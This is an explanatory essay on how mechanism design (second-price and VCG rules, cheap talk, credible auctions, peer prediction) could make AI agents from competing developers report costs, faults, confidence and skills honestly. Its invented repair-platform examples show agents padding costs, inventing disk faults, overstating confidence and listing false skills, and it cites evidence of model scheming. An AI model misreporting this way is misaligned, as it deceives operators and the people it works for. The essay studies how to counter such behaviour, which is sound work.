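# Honest Reporting Among AI Agents from Rival Developers: Incentives When Reports Cannot Be Verified

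## The reporting problem and the terms needed to state it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans and carries out tasks with little supervision. Companies now run their agents on platforms where other companies' agents also work. These agents have to tell the platform, or one another, things that others can't easily check, such as what a job will cost them, what they observed, how sure they are, and what they are able to do. When the companies compete, an agent can gain more by reporting falsely than by reporting truthfully. Mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for self-interested participants who hold private information, can be used to ask whether the platform's rules can make honest reporting an agent's best choice. Economists built the theory for people and firms, starting with work on auctions in the 1960s, and researchers have only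 recently begun to test it on language models.

In an invented example, a company runs a platform that assigns server-repair jobs to three agents, A, B and C, each from a different developer. The company is the platform's operator, which means it collects the agents' reports and applies the rules. A report here is any statement by an agent that the rules take as input. The platform is a shared deployment because agents from more than one developer act on it and exchange reports.

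Repairing a certain server would cost agent A $40, B $55 and C $70. The operator gives the job to the agent that reports the lowest cost and pays it the amount it reported. A breaks even if it reports its true cost, but if B and C report theirs, A can report $54, still win the job and make $14.

The operator also relies on the agents for observations. It sends them to inspect servers and pays a fixed fee for replacing any disk that the inspecting agent reports as failing. B inspects a healthy machine, reports a failing disk and collects the fee for an unnecessary replacement. The server runs afterwards, as it would have without the replacement, so the operator cannot tell from the result that B lied.

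For difficult repairs, the operator asks each agent how likely it is to succeed, picks the one that reports the highest chance, and pays it $100 for the attempt. B honestly reports 80%. C puts its own chance at 60% but reports 95%, so it gets the job. If the repair fails, C can still claim its report was honest, because an agent with a true 95% chance also fails one time in twenty.

Claims about ability come before all of this, because the operator only invites agents that list the right skills. A's developer lists storage array repair, although its agent has never managed it, because the listing costs nothing and brings in work. A developer can also lie by understating its agent's abilities. If it finds small jobs unprofitable, it can leave them off its list even though its agent could do them well, and the operator then pays a more expensive rival.

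Each of these lies is profitable only because of a particular rule. C's exaggeration is profitable because the $100 is paid whether or not the repair works, and A's padding is profitable because the operator pays whatever A asks for.

### Why the operator cannot simply check

Some of the difficulty comes from how language-model agents work. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) considers systems in which a supervisor hands subtasks to other agents and combines their answers. It gives three reasons why the supervisor knows less than the agents do. First, each agent works from its own context window, the limited text a model can take into account at one time, and the supervisor has not seen what passed through it. Second, an agent's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers fixed in training, and even someone who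 can read these numbers will find it very hard to work out what computation they perform. Third, the supervisor usually sees only an explanation, which the agent typically composes after the fact, and not the agent's reasoning.

Commercial secrecy makes reports on the repair platform even harder to verify, because a developer has little reason to show its model, its instructions to the agent or its logs to an operator that also deals with its competitors.

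Checking reports is also expensive. To find out whether B saw a failing disk, the operator must have someone else inspect the server, which is the job it was paying B to do. An operator that checks every report this way pays for each inspection twice. It can instead check a fraction of the reports, a practice known as auditing, but then most reports remain unverified.

The four kinds of report also differ in what a check could establish, however much the operator spent on it. A report's ground truth is the fact it is about, as an independent check would establish it. For a fault, this is the state of the disk, which a second inspection can find as long as nobody has thrown the disk away. For an ability, a trial job gives at least some evidence. A cost is recorded in the developer's accounts, but where one computing bill covers thousands of jobs, the cost of a single job depends partly on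 how the developer divides the bill. Confidence is the hardest to check. The ground truth is whether the repair worked, and one success or failure is compatible with both 60% and 95% confidence. Only a long run of C's repairs would reveal that it habitually overstates its chances.

### Whose interests are at stake

The operator wants working servers at a low price. The developer, which built and trained the agent, wants fees and a good reputation. The agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. This may be the developer or a repair firm that rents agent A and takes the profit or loss on each job. The firm and the developer may want different things. If the developer charges the firm for every job, it gains when A wins work on which the firm loses money. The agent has no money of its own. Its goals depend on its instructions and on its training, which the developer controls.

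Rauba and colleagues argue that economists already have the right model for such arrangements, the principal-agent problem. One party, the principal, delegates work to an agent that knows more and wants something different. On the repair platform, the operator is the principal. Agency loss is the gap between the outcome the principal wanted and the one it gets, and it has two sources. In adverse selection, the agent hides information it had before the work began, as when A conceals its true cost. In moral hazard, the agent hides what it does once the work has begun, as when A skimps on the repair.

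Their worked example concerns the second. A mine owner cannot see whether an employee works hard. Hard work raises the chance of finding $2,000 worth of gold from one in three to two in three, and without a find the mine yields $500. On a flat wage the employee has no reason to work hard, and the owner can expect $1,000. If the owner instead pays $100 only when the employee finds gold, which is enough in the example to make the effort worthwhile, the expected profit rises to about $1,433. The bonus works because both sides can see the gold. An operator could similarly discourage careless work by paying only for repairs that succeed. But this would not stop A from misstating its cost, because the outcome of a repair doesn't reveal that cost.

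Rauba and colleagues base their claim that the agents' goals conflict with the supervisor's largely on evidence of scheming, which is a model's covert pursuit of goals that nobody gave it. Some of this evidence comes from simulated settings, and a sceptic may doubt how far it applies to ordinary work. Rivalry between developers creates a conflict even if no agent schemes. If one company owned the platform and all three agents, A's padded cost would only move $14 within the company, which could also read the logs and retrain the agent. With three separate owners, the operator really loses the $14, C's exaggeration takes a job away from B, and nobody can inspect all three agents. Obedience doesn't prevent false reports here, because an agent may obey a developer or principal that profits from them.

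### Mechanisms and incentive compatibility

A mechanism is a rule that turns the participants' reports into an outcome and, usually, into payments. Rauba and colleagues write it as a pair (x, m). The decision rule x fixes what happens, for instance which agent gets the job. The transfer rule m fixes the transfers, the amounts that each participant receives or pays. If θᵢ stands for what agent i privately knows, its payoff is

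vᵢ = uᵢ(x, θᵢ) + mᵢ

where uᵢ is the value of the outcome to the agent before any payment. When A wins the job, uᵢ is −$40, the cost of the repair. A transfer of $54 leaves it with $14. Rauba and colleagues also require the transfers to add up to no more than zero, so that the mechanism needs no outside money. The repair platform does not meet this condition, since the operator is buying something and pays for it.

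A set of strategies is an equilibrium if no participant can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. Suppose the operator pays the reported cost, reports come in whole dollars, and the agents report $54, $55 and $70. B and C could win only by reporting less than their own costs, and A would risk losing the job if it asked for more. These reports are therefore an equilibrium even though A's is false, so equilibrium alone does not guarantee honesty.

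A dominant strategy is one that is best whatever the others do. If the operator still gives the job to the agent that reports the lowest cost, but pays it the second-lowest reported cost, A receives $55 whether it reports $40 or $54. Reporting more than $55 would lose A the job and its $15 profit, and reporting less than $40 could only win it extra jobs at a price below its cost. Honest reporting is therefore A's dominant strategy, and A can follow it without knowing anything about B and C.

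A mechanism is incentive compatible when honest reporting is a best strategy. The strong version asks for this whatever the others report. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, use the term in this sense. With rᵢ for any report that agent i might make and r₋ᵢ for the reports of everyone else, the condition is that for all rᵢ and r₋ᵢ

uᵢ(x(θᵢ, r₋ᵢ), θᵢ) + mᵢ(θᵢ, r₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(x(rᵢ, r₋ᵢ), θᵢ) + mᵢ(rᵢ, r₋ᵢ)

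The left side is the agent's payoff from reporting the truth, and the right side is its payoff from reporting anything else. A weaker version requires only that honesty be best on average when the other agents are honest too. Suppose A and B inspect the same server, and the operator pays both if their reports agree. If A saw a fault and expects that B probably saw it too and will report it, A does best to report the fault. If A expects B to report "no fault" every time, A does better to report "no fault" as well. An operator whose rule achieves only the weaker version is therefore also relying on what each agent expects of its rivals.

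### Lies and mistakes

A report is dishonest if it departs from what the agent has observed or believes, and false if it departs from the ground truth. A report can be either one without being the other. A may misread a log and report in good faith that a failing disk is healthy. B may see nothing wrong, report a fault to get the fee, and be right by luck.

Incentive compatibility concerns only the step from belief to report. Even a perfect payment rule would not correct A's misreading, though a reward for accuracy might lead A's developer to build a better log reader. Audits have the opposite limitation, since a second inspection would catch A's error but miss B's lie. An operator that fines every false report therefore fines some honest agents, and has to decide how many of those fines it can accept.

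It is also hard to tell what a language model agent believed. Its own explanation is weak evidence, for the reason Rauba and colleagues give. Experimenters avoid this problem by supplying the private information themselves. Albayaydh and Zhao write a valuation into each model's prompt and compare it with the one the model later discloses. They count a violation only where the difference changes the outcome in the agent's favour. Language models do misreport in tests of this kind, some much more than others. The operator of a real platform cannot make this comparison because it did not write the prompt.

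### What the agent protocols carry

Agents from different developers already exchange messages through common standards. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, lets one agent delegate work to another. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, has hosted both since August 2026. The foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations back A2A, including direct competitors. Backing a protocol takes less commitment than using it, however, and Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, counted only 5 of 22 AI firms using A2A that November.

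*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for programmers, explains that the A2A protocol standardises tasks, the messages about them, the artifacts that a task produces, and agent cards. An agent card is a file in which an agent's provider publishes who the agent is, what it can do, where to reach it and how to log in. By design, the protocol treats the other agent as opaque, so its tools, memory, model and plans stay private from the client.

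An agent claims its abilities on its card. The card lists skills using names, tags and examples that have no agreed meaning, and routing software uses these to choose an agent for a job. Ghumare finds the examples "closer to product copy than to documentation". The A2A Protocol documentation describes catalogues of cards that clients can search by skill, so listing an extra skill can put an agent in front of more customers. The protocol does have rules for some entries. If a card does not declare support for push notifications, the agent must answer any request for them with an error. No comparable rule covers the claim that an agent can repair storage arrays, or the status "completed", which the agent that did the work sets itself.

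Version 1.0 of A2A, from March 2026, specified how to sign a card cryptographically. The provider signs a standardised form of the card with a private key, and verification fails after any later alteration, such as an attacker changing only the web address in a copy of a trusted card. Ghumare notes that this secures the card's integrity but leaves the client to decide whether to trust the key's owner. Once a client knows whose key it is, a valid signature shows who wrote the card, but A's developer can still sign its false claim about storage arrays and the signature will verify.

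MCP has the same gap. Under the version of 28 July 2026, every request carries the protocol version and the client's identity and capabilities (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Tools can carry annotations, for example that a tool only reads data. In a post of March 2026, the Model Context Protocol maintainers stress that all annotations are hints, because a server can label a tool read-only and still delete the user's files. Clients must therefore distrust annotations unless they come from a server they trust, and a tool without annotations counts as potentially destructive. Where safety depends on an annotation being true, the maintainers advise enforcement by other means, such as network controls or a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can do. This advice is sound for preventing file deletion, but a sandbox cannot make A's true cost $54 or show that it is $40.

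The remaining option is to give agents an incentive to report truthfully, and here the protocols offer little. Albayaydh and Zhao observe that A2A and MCP specify transport and discovery but do not address whether an exchange resists strategic manipulation. Even transfers run through a separate payment protocol alongside A2A. Operators can build mechanisms on top of these protocols, and some have begun to. Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a customer's agent negotiates with a hotel's agent over a room. The buyer sets a mandate, the seller submits a sealed bid, and fixed code with no language model determines whether a deal is possible. This is a mechanism in the full sense, but whether the hotel should bid its true minimum depends on how the code sets the price. If a higher bid can raise what the guest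 pays, the hotel has the same reason as agent A to inflate its figure.

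## Theory: payments and rules that make honest reports of preferences or costs optimal

An operator that wants honest cost reports could choose among many rules, such as sealed offers, several rounds of bidding or haggling. The revelation principle spares economists from examining each one. If a rule produces some outcome when the agents play their best strategies, the operator can get the same outcome by asking the agents for their private information, under a rule that makes honest answers a best strategy.

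### The revelation principle

The proof turns one rule into the other. Suppose the first rule gives the job to the lowest bidder and pays it what it asked for. Each of the three agents knows its own cost, but knows only that each rival's cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $100. In equilibrium, each agent asks for its cost plus a third of the gap between its cost and $100. Agent A, whose cost is $40, asks for $60. B, whose cost is $55, asks for $70, and C, whose cost is $70, asks for $80. A gets the job and is paid $60.

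The operator can add a program that takes the agents' reported costs, works out their padded offers and submits them under this rule. If A reports its true cost of $40, the program offers $60 on A's behalf. If A reports $46 instead, the program offers $64. But A could have offered $64 under the original rule, where $60 was its best offer, so the false report cannot help it. The same argument covers every other false report and every other rule. If the agents' original strategies were dominant, honesty is dominant with the program in place. If they were only an equilibrium, honesty is best as long as the others are honest too.

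This kind of honesty saves the operator no money, because the program pads A's reported cost as A would have, and A still receives $60 for a $40 job. The principle is useful mainly for proving impossibility. If no rule with honest reporting can reach some goal, then no rule can. The argument assumes that the operator runs the program it announced.

### One job at the second-lowest price

With the program in place, A's best report still depends on what it expects B and C to do. The second-price rule removes this dependence by paying the winner the second-lowest report. As before, A wins by honestly reporting its $40 cost, receives $55, and cannot raise its $15 profit with any other report.

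B and C cannot gain by misreporting either. B can win only by reporting less than $40. A's report would then set the price at $40, and B would lose $15 on a repair that costs it $55. C would lose $30 in the same way. If B or C raises its report, it still doesn't get the job.

The same argument holds for any figures. Let c be an agent's cost and p the lowest report among its rivals. If the agent reports less than p, it wins and is paid p whatever its exact report, so it earns p − c. If it reports more than p, it loses and earns nothing. It therefore does better by winning when c is below p and by losing when c is above p, and an honest report produces the better result in both cases.

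The operator again pays more than the repair costs. If rivals' costs vary as in the earlier example, it pays the same on average under both rules. It can limit the payment by announcing a ceiling before the reports come in. With a ceiling of $50, A still reports honestly and receives $50, but if every agent's cost exceeds $50, the server stays broken. The proof also assumes that each agent cares only about its own profit and reports independently, so it doesn't cover cases where B reports $41 to hurt A or where agents collude.

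### The general rule

Vickrey described the second-price auction in 1961, and Clarke and Groves later extended the idea to any decision that affects several participants. In the resulting Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, the operator chooses the outcome x* with the highest total value according to the reports. Agent i then receives the transfer

mᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ uⱼ(x*, rⱼ) − W₋ᵢ

The sum is the value of x* to all the other agents, as they reported it. W₋ᵢ is the highest total they could have reached if agent i had not been there. The transfer thus equals agent i's effect on everyone else. Adding the agent's own value gives its payoff:

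uᵢ(x*, θᵢ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ uⱼ(x*, rⱼ) − W₋ᵢ

Agent i cannot influence W₋ᵢ. The other two terms add up to the total value of the outcome, counting i's true value and the others' reported values. If i reports honestly, the operator picks x* to maximize this total, so a false report cannot raise it. *Sequential mechanism design* (2007) states as a lemma that a false report that leaves the decision unchanged also leaves the agent's payoff unchanged, so A gains nothing by reporting $50. *Ex-Post Equilibrium and VCG Mechanisms* (2012) states that honesty is the only strategy that is at least as good as every other in all VCG games, apart from adding the same constant to every value.

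For the single repair, the others bear no cost when A does the job, but without A, B would do it at a cost of $55. A's transfer is therefore 0 − (−55) = $55, the second-lowest report. A's profit of $15 equals the reduction in total cost from its participation, consistent with the general formula in *Iterative Vickrey Auctions via Linear Programming* (2025).

To calculate the others' best total "if agent i had not been there", the operator has to leave out every outcome that uses agent i. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead defines W₋ᵢ as the others' best total over all outcomes, and gives a theorem that participants then never lose by taking part, provided that nobody places a negative value on any outcome. A repair cost is a negative value, so the theorem does not apply here. Under that definition, the operator would count "A does the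 job" among the outcomes available to the others without A. W₋ᵢ would be zero, and A would receive nothing for $40 of work. A would therefore stay away, even though honesty would still be its dominant strategy once it had joined.

The general rule goes beyond a plain second-price auction when jobs compete for the same agents. Suppose two servers need repair and each agent can take only one. The costs are:

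| Agent | Server 1 | Server 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | $40 | $30 |
| B | $55 | $60 |
| C | $70 | $50 |

A is cheapest on both servers, but the assignment with the lowest total cost, $85, sends B to server 1 and A to server 2. Without A, the best assignment would cost $105. B's cost is $55, so A receives $105 − $55 = $50 and earns $20 after its cost of $30. B receives $60 and earns $5, so the operator pays $110 for $85 of work. By misreporting, A could get itself sent to server 1 instead. C would then take server 2 at $50, and A would receive $55 but earn only $15 after its cost of $40.

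On a large platform, the operator may be unable to find the cheapest assignment, but the proof that honesty is optimal assumes that it does. *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (2011) points out that if the operator uses a faster but imperfect algorithm, rational agents may lie to exploit its flaws. For example, an agent that knows the algorithm misses a good assignment can misstate its costs so that the algorithm chooses it. Reporting can also become impractical. An agent whose costs depend on which of 20 servers it repairs together would have to report a cost for each of more than a million combinations.

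### What no rule can achieve

An operator cannot always use payments. Suppose it must choose one maintenance day for all three agents and lets them vote, with ties going to the latest day. A likes Friday best, then Saturday, then Sunday. B votes for Saturday and C for Sunday. If A votes honestly for Friday, the three days tie and Sunday, A's last choice, is selected. A can get Saturday by voting for it instead, so it does better by misstating its favourite.

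Gibbard (1973) and Satterthwaite (1975) proved that no better way of counting would solve this in general. If a rule uses no payments or random choice, at least three outcomes can occur, and participants may rank them in any order, then honest ranking is a dominant strategy for everyone only if one participant is a dictator, meaning that its favourite always wins. The theorem does not apply to VCG because money narrows the possible preferences, since every agent prefers more of it and trades it against outcomes at a steady rate. Albayaydh and Zhao cite the theorem to warn that honesty in a single-item VCG auction is provable but is a narrower guarantee than people tend to expect from mechanism design.

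Some rules also avoid the theorem without money. Majority voting between two options gives nobody a reason to lie. If each agent has an ideal date and dislikes dates more the further they are from it, the operator can ask for ideal dates and choose the middle one. If the ideal dates are the 3rd, 10th and 20th, the operator picks the 10th. The agent that wants the 20th can change the result only by naming a date before the 10th, which would move the result further from the 20th.

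Payments have their own limit when both sides of a trade have private information. Suppose B has already won a job that would cost it $55, and A could do it for $40. If B subcontracts the job to A, they save $15. Under VCG, B pays A's cost of $40 and A receives B's value of $55, so somebody else has to contribute $15, which is the entire gain from the trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that no rule can bring about every worthwhile trade, leave both sides willing to take part, and run without a subsidy, even if honesty only has to be optimal when the other side is honest too. The proof assumes that the buyer's value and the seller's cost are independent, that each can fall anywhere in a continuous range, and that the ranges overlap so that trade is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not.

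The loss can be moderate. If B's value and A's cost are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, the best rule without a subsidy allows a trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least $25. This rule captures about 84% of the possible gains, but it loses A and B's $15 saving. The theorem does not affect the repair platform's own purchases, because the operator brings in money from outside, but it does affect agents that subcontract to one another and the negotiation between a guest's agent and a hotel's agent in Cognizant's demonstration. No pricing code there can guarantee both honest bids from both sides and every worthwhile booking unless someone covers a shortfall.

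VCG also assumes that each agent's value depends only on what that agent knows. Suppose A has inspected a server and knows whether it is corroded. A's cost is $40 either way, but corrosion raises B's cost from $30 to $90. The operator should send A if the server is corroded and B if it is not. But A profits from the job whenever it pays more than $40, whatever the state of the server, so it will report whichever state earns it more profit. Paying exactly $40 would make A indifferent, but the operator doesn't know A's cost. If A's cost were $39, it would always report corrosion at that price, and if it were $41, it never would.

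In *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001) proved a general version of this. When agents hold several separate pieces of information that affect other agents' values, no rule can both produce the efficient decision and make honest reporting even an equilibrium, except in special cases. Such a rule can exist if each agent's information amounts to a single number that matters more to its own value than to its rivals'. The proof concerns payments that depend on reports alone, so an operator that later sees the server for itself has more options. The theorem seriously limits a platform on which the same agents report both costs and observations.

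### Reports without payments

Many reports have no payment attached. When an agent tells the operator how serious a fault is, the operator may simply use the message to decide how much to spend. Economists call messages cheap talk when they cost nothing to send, bind nobody and cannot be verified. The list of skills on an agent card is also cheap talk.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much such messages can convey. In the standard example of their model, a fault has a severity θ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the agent knows it. The operator chooses a repair budget a on the same scale and wants it to equal θ, while the agent wants it to equal θ + b, where b is the agent's bias. The operator's payoff is −(a − θ)², and the agent's is −(a − θ − b)².

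With a bias of 0.1, an agent whose figures the operator believed would add 0.1 to each of them. The operator would learn to subtract 0.1, the agent would then add more, and exact figures would lose their meaning. Only ranges can survive. In equilibrium the agent reveals which of N intervals contains θ, and the operator sets the budget at the middle of that interval. At the boundary between two intervals, the agent must be indifferent between the two budgets. Its preferred budget there, which is the boundary plus b, must therefore lie halfway between them. It follows that each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest has length t, the lengths add up to

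Nt + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

Since t must be positive, N intervals are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. For b = 0.1, this expression equals 0.4 with two intervals and 1.2 with three, so the agent can send at most two distinguishable messages. The operator responds to "below 0.3" with a budget of 0.15 and to "above 0.3" with a budget of 0.65. A bias of 0.01 allows up to seven messages, and with a bias of 0.25 or more the operator learns nothing. These are upper limits, because there is always an equilibrium in which the operator ignores every message. Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the original proof that such interval equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof of the theorem in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*.

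The operator can do much better by committing to a rule in advance. Suppose it promises to grant any budget the agent requests up to 0.9. An agent with a bias of 0.1 requests θ + 0.1 until it reaches the ceiling. The operator's average squared error is then about 0.009, compared with 0.031 for the two messages and 0.083 for no communication. By the revelation principle, the operator can get the same result by asking for the true severity and adding 0.1 itself, up to the ceiling. The agent then reports truthfully without being paid to, but the operator has to accept slightly inflated budgets and know roughly how large the bias is.

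Unreliable communication can also help. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, added a chance that the operator receives a random message instead of the agent's. In the same example, a small enough amount of noise can improve the result for almost every size of bias. They trace the idea to Myerson's example of a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. The sender releases it in only one of two situations. When no pigeon comes, the receiver can't tell whether it got lost or was never sent, and this uncertainty makes the sender willing to communicate at all.

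All of this assumes that agents can lie and that lying itself carries no penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with an older approach in which information is verifiable, so agents can withhold it but cannot lie. For example, an agent could withhold tamper-proof logs of past repairs but not falsify them, so the operator could treat missing logs as bad news. The operator could not treat a skill missing from an agent's card the same way, because any developer can type one in.

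### When the operator breaks its own rules

The second-price rule gives A a reason to be honest only if the operator pays what the rule requires. After receiving reports of $40, $55 and $70, the operator could tell A that the second-lowest report was $41 and pay it $41 instead of the $55 it owes. A could not detect the lie, because it sees only its own report and its payment, and both are consistent with a rival report of $41. An agent that expects this treatment will again report more than its true cost.

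Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, study this problem for a seller who communicates privately with each bidder. They call a departure from the rules safe if each bidder sees only what they could have seen had the seller followed the rules. A mechanism is credible if the seller does at least as well by following the rules as by any safe departure. A bidder who offers $100 and is charged $99 cannot tell whether anyone bid $99. They quote a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the second-highest bid was considerably lower. They also cite an industry newsletter that describes operators of online advertising auctions raising the minimum price after the bids have arrived.

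"Credible Auctions: A Trilemma" proves that an auction can have at most two of three properties: it asks for each bid only once, it makes honesty a dominant strategy, and it is credible. An auction is credible if the auctioneer cannot gain by breaking the rules in ways bidders would not detect. The result covers revenue-maximising auctions in which only winners pay and the bidders' values are independent and drawn from the same distribution. A sealed auction in which winners pay their own bids is credible, but bidders have reason to bid less than their true values. The second-price auction makes honesty dominant but is not credible. An ascending auction is credible and gives bidders a dominant strategy, but it takes many rounds.

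On the repair platform, the ascending auction becomes a price that starts high and falls until one agent remains. C leaves at $70 and B at $55, so A gets the job at $55. The operator could pretend that B is still there and lower the price further. But it doesn't know that A's cost is $40, and if A leaves too, nobody is left to do the repair. With the right ceiling price, this risk outweighs the possible saving. Akbarpour and Li point out that the revelation principle is a poor guide here, because a rule that requires full reports gives the operator the information it needs to cheat.

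Having all agents announce their reports publicly and simultaneously would solve the problem, but developers would have to reveal their costs to competitors. Publishing only the final price does not help much, because if the operator announces $41, B and C can each believe the other reported it.

Cryptography is another way to hold the operator to its rules. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2026) considers an operator that wants to keep the rule itself secret, perhaps because a ceiling price would reveal what a working server is worth to it. The operator could entrust the rule to a mediator, but the mediator might leak it. The paper retells a story in which Goethe gave his lawyer a secret minimum price for a publisher to beat, and the lawyer told the publisher.

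The protocol replaces the mediator with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The operator first publishes a string of numbers that fixes the rule without revealing it, and proves that the hidden rule is incentive compatible and that honest participants cannot lose by joining. The agents then submit their reports. Finally, the operator announces the outcome and proves that it follows from the fixed rule. These guarantees rely on standard assumptions that certain problems, such as factoring large numbers, are hard to compute, so they hold against parties without exceedingly large computing power. They also leave a small chance of failure, which the designers can set.

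The protocol prevents the operator from changing the rule after seeing the reports. It does less to keep agents' costs secret, because the verification procedure takes all messages as input, including the reports. In principle, each agent could publish a sealed commitment to its cost, and the operator could prove that $55 was the second-lowest of the sealed figures. Even then, the operator could register a sham agent that reports $41, so the platform would also need to check who is behind each agent.

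### Preferences that change with the prompt

Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), argues that VCG fails for language-model agents because the same model may prefer outcome a to outcome a′ under one prompt and a′ to a under another, a problem that would not arise with people or firms. Guo presents a theorem that, for any payment scheme, there is some assignment of prompts under which honest reporting is no longer a dominant strategy for at least one agent. The claim is limited to VCG, and Guo notes that the failure may be unlikely under many natural prompts.

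Guo's proof contains a sign error. It charges agent 1 the others' total value under the chosen outcome, minus their total without agent 1. VCG reverses this subtraction, so an agent pays for the harm it does to others. Suppose that, under the prompt it actually has, agent 1 values a at $10 more than a′, and the other agents together value a at $11 more than a′. If agent 1 misreports so that the operator chooses a′, it loses $10 in value. Guo's rule also lowers its charge by $11, for a net gain of $1, whereas VCG raises its charge by $11, for a total loss of $21. Guo's example therefore shows only that agents will lie if the operator charges them for benefiting others.

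Correcting the sign removes the counterexample, and the standard proof shows that there are no others as long as the agent has a definite valuation when it reports. The proof covers every possible valuation, so it holds even if the valuation came from a prompt. VCG does not protect against a prompt that changes between the report and the result, a model that cannot work out what its instructions imply about an outcome, or a rival that can insert text into the agent's prompt.

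Guo's measurements also suggest that preference reversals are a smaller problem than errors in short-range reasoning. The thesis uses 500 games from a benchmark of strategic play to estimate how often four models from 2023 and 2024 depart from their best choice. Short-range reasoning errors account for 11 to 19 percentage points of that rate, and preference reversals for 1.5 to 3.1. These estimates come from older models playing games and do not measure how models bid in actual auctions.

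The thesis recommends obviously strategy-proof mechanisms, in which, at each point where an agent must choose, the worst result of honest play is at least as good as the best result of departing from it. This advice makes sense even without the theorem. When the falling price reaches $60, A can leave with nothing, or stay until $40 and at worst also get nothing. A can see that staying is safe without considering what its rivals will do. With sealed second-price reports, A has to consider what the others might have reported to see that honesty is best. The falling-price format also holds the operator to its announced rules.

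### Whose preference the report should express

In the repair example, the firm that rents agent A bears the $40 cost and receives the transfer, and the prompt is one way it tells the agent what it wants. If the firm decides to avoid night work and changes the prompt accordingly, its preference has changed, and VCG makes an honest report of the new preference optimal. If the firm only rewords the prompt and A now reports $60 for the same job, A has misreported the firm's cost. B gets the job and the firm forgoes $15. That loss gives the firm a reason to test its prompts, but the payment rule does not correct the agent.

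In Guo's main example, a single compliance assistant serves a financial institution that wants lenient interpretations of the rules, regulators that want strict ones, and auditors that want reproducible ones. Guo treats their different prompts as one agent's shifting preferences. It is more natural to treat the three as separate participants, each with its own valuation, and VCG then applies in the usual way. Sharing a model raises concerns about coordination between them, but it doesn't make their preferences unstable.

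The theory does not guarantee honest reports when one party controls the report and another bears the result. Suppose B's developer charges the firm renting B a fee for every job, and has trained B to win as many jobs as it can. B reports $39 and wins the repair, and the firm receives $40 for work that costs it $55. The firm loses $15 and the developer collects its fee. Under the second-price rule, honesty was the best policy for the firm, but the developer's training determined what B reported. An operator relying on VCG needs to know who receives the transfers and whether that party can make the agent report its costs faithfully.

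## Theory: scoring unverifiable reports against other agents' reports

A second-price rule makes A report its true cost because A bears that cost if it wins. B bears no such cost when it falsely reports a failing disk, but the operator can send C to inspect the same server. The condition of the disk affects what both agents see, so C's report is evidence of what B saw. Peer prediction uses this connection to pay each agent according to how its report relates to other agents' reports, without the operator ever checking the disk.

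### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest version would pay B whenever its report matches C's. Suppose half of all disks are sound and half are worn, and an inspection finds no fault in 85% of sound disks and 45% of worn ones. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) use these probabilities in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* to illustrate their method, which they designed for product reviews. If B finds a fault, the disk is probably worn, but C still has a 54% chance of finding none. B is therefore more likely to be paid if it reports "no fault".

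Miller and colleagues pay for prediction instead. The operator takes B's report and works out what an agent that saw this should expect C to report. If B reports a fault, the forecast is 54% "no fault" and 46% "fault". If B reports no fault, it is 71% and 29%. The operator then compares the forecast with C's actual report, using a proper scoring rule, which is a formula that gives the highest expected payment for stating one's true probabilities. In the logarithmic rule, the score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to C's report. If B found a fault and reports it, its expected score is

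0.54 ln 0.54 + 0.46 ln 0.46 ≈ −0.69

If B found a fault but reports "no fault", its expected score is

0.54 ln 0.71 + 0.46 ln 0.29 ≈ −0.75

Honesty is better, even though C will probably disagree with B. The operator can add a constant to make all payments positive, or multiply them all by the same amount, without changing which report is best. B doesn't have to calculate anything, but it has to trust the operator's arithmetic.

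The method works only if what an agent saw changes what it expects the others to report. Miller and colleagues call this condition stochastic relevance and show that it fails only by coincidence. Even when the condition holds, an honest report is guaranteed to be B's best choice only if C also reports honestly.

An agent with an outside interest needs a larger reward to report honestly. Suppose B finds no fault but would make $65 on an unnecessary replacement if it reported a fault. The false report lowers its expected score by about 0.065, so the operator has to pay about $1,000 per point to offset that gain. B's payment for an honest report then varies by about $900 depending on what C reports. Miller and colleagues suggest averaging B's score over several other agents, which reduces the variation from those agents' mistakes but not from B's uncertainty about the disk.

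The operator also has to know how common worn disks are and how often inspections find faults, and B has to agree with its figures. If B knows that this batch of disks is unusually bad, an honest report may lead the operator to a forecast B considers wrong, and B may misreport to get a better one. Miller and colleagues would let agents report such knowledge too, preferably before the inspection, because afterwards an agent may confuse what it knew before with what it has just seen.

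Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, spares the operator from knowing these figures, although the agents still have to share them. Each agent gives its answer and also predicts what share of agents will give each answer. The score for an answer is

log (actual share of agents giving it ÷ geometric mean of the predicted shares)

and a second score rewards accurate predictions. If 30% of agents report a fault and the mean prediction was 20%, each fault report earns ln 1.5, or about 0.41. An agent that has seen a fault has reason to think that faults are more common than the other agents believe. It therefore expects fault reports to exceed their predicted share, and does best by reporting the fault, provided the others answer honestly. Prelec's original proof needs a large number of participants, so it does not cover a platform with three agents.

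### Comparing reports across many tasks

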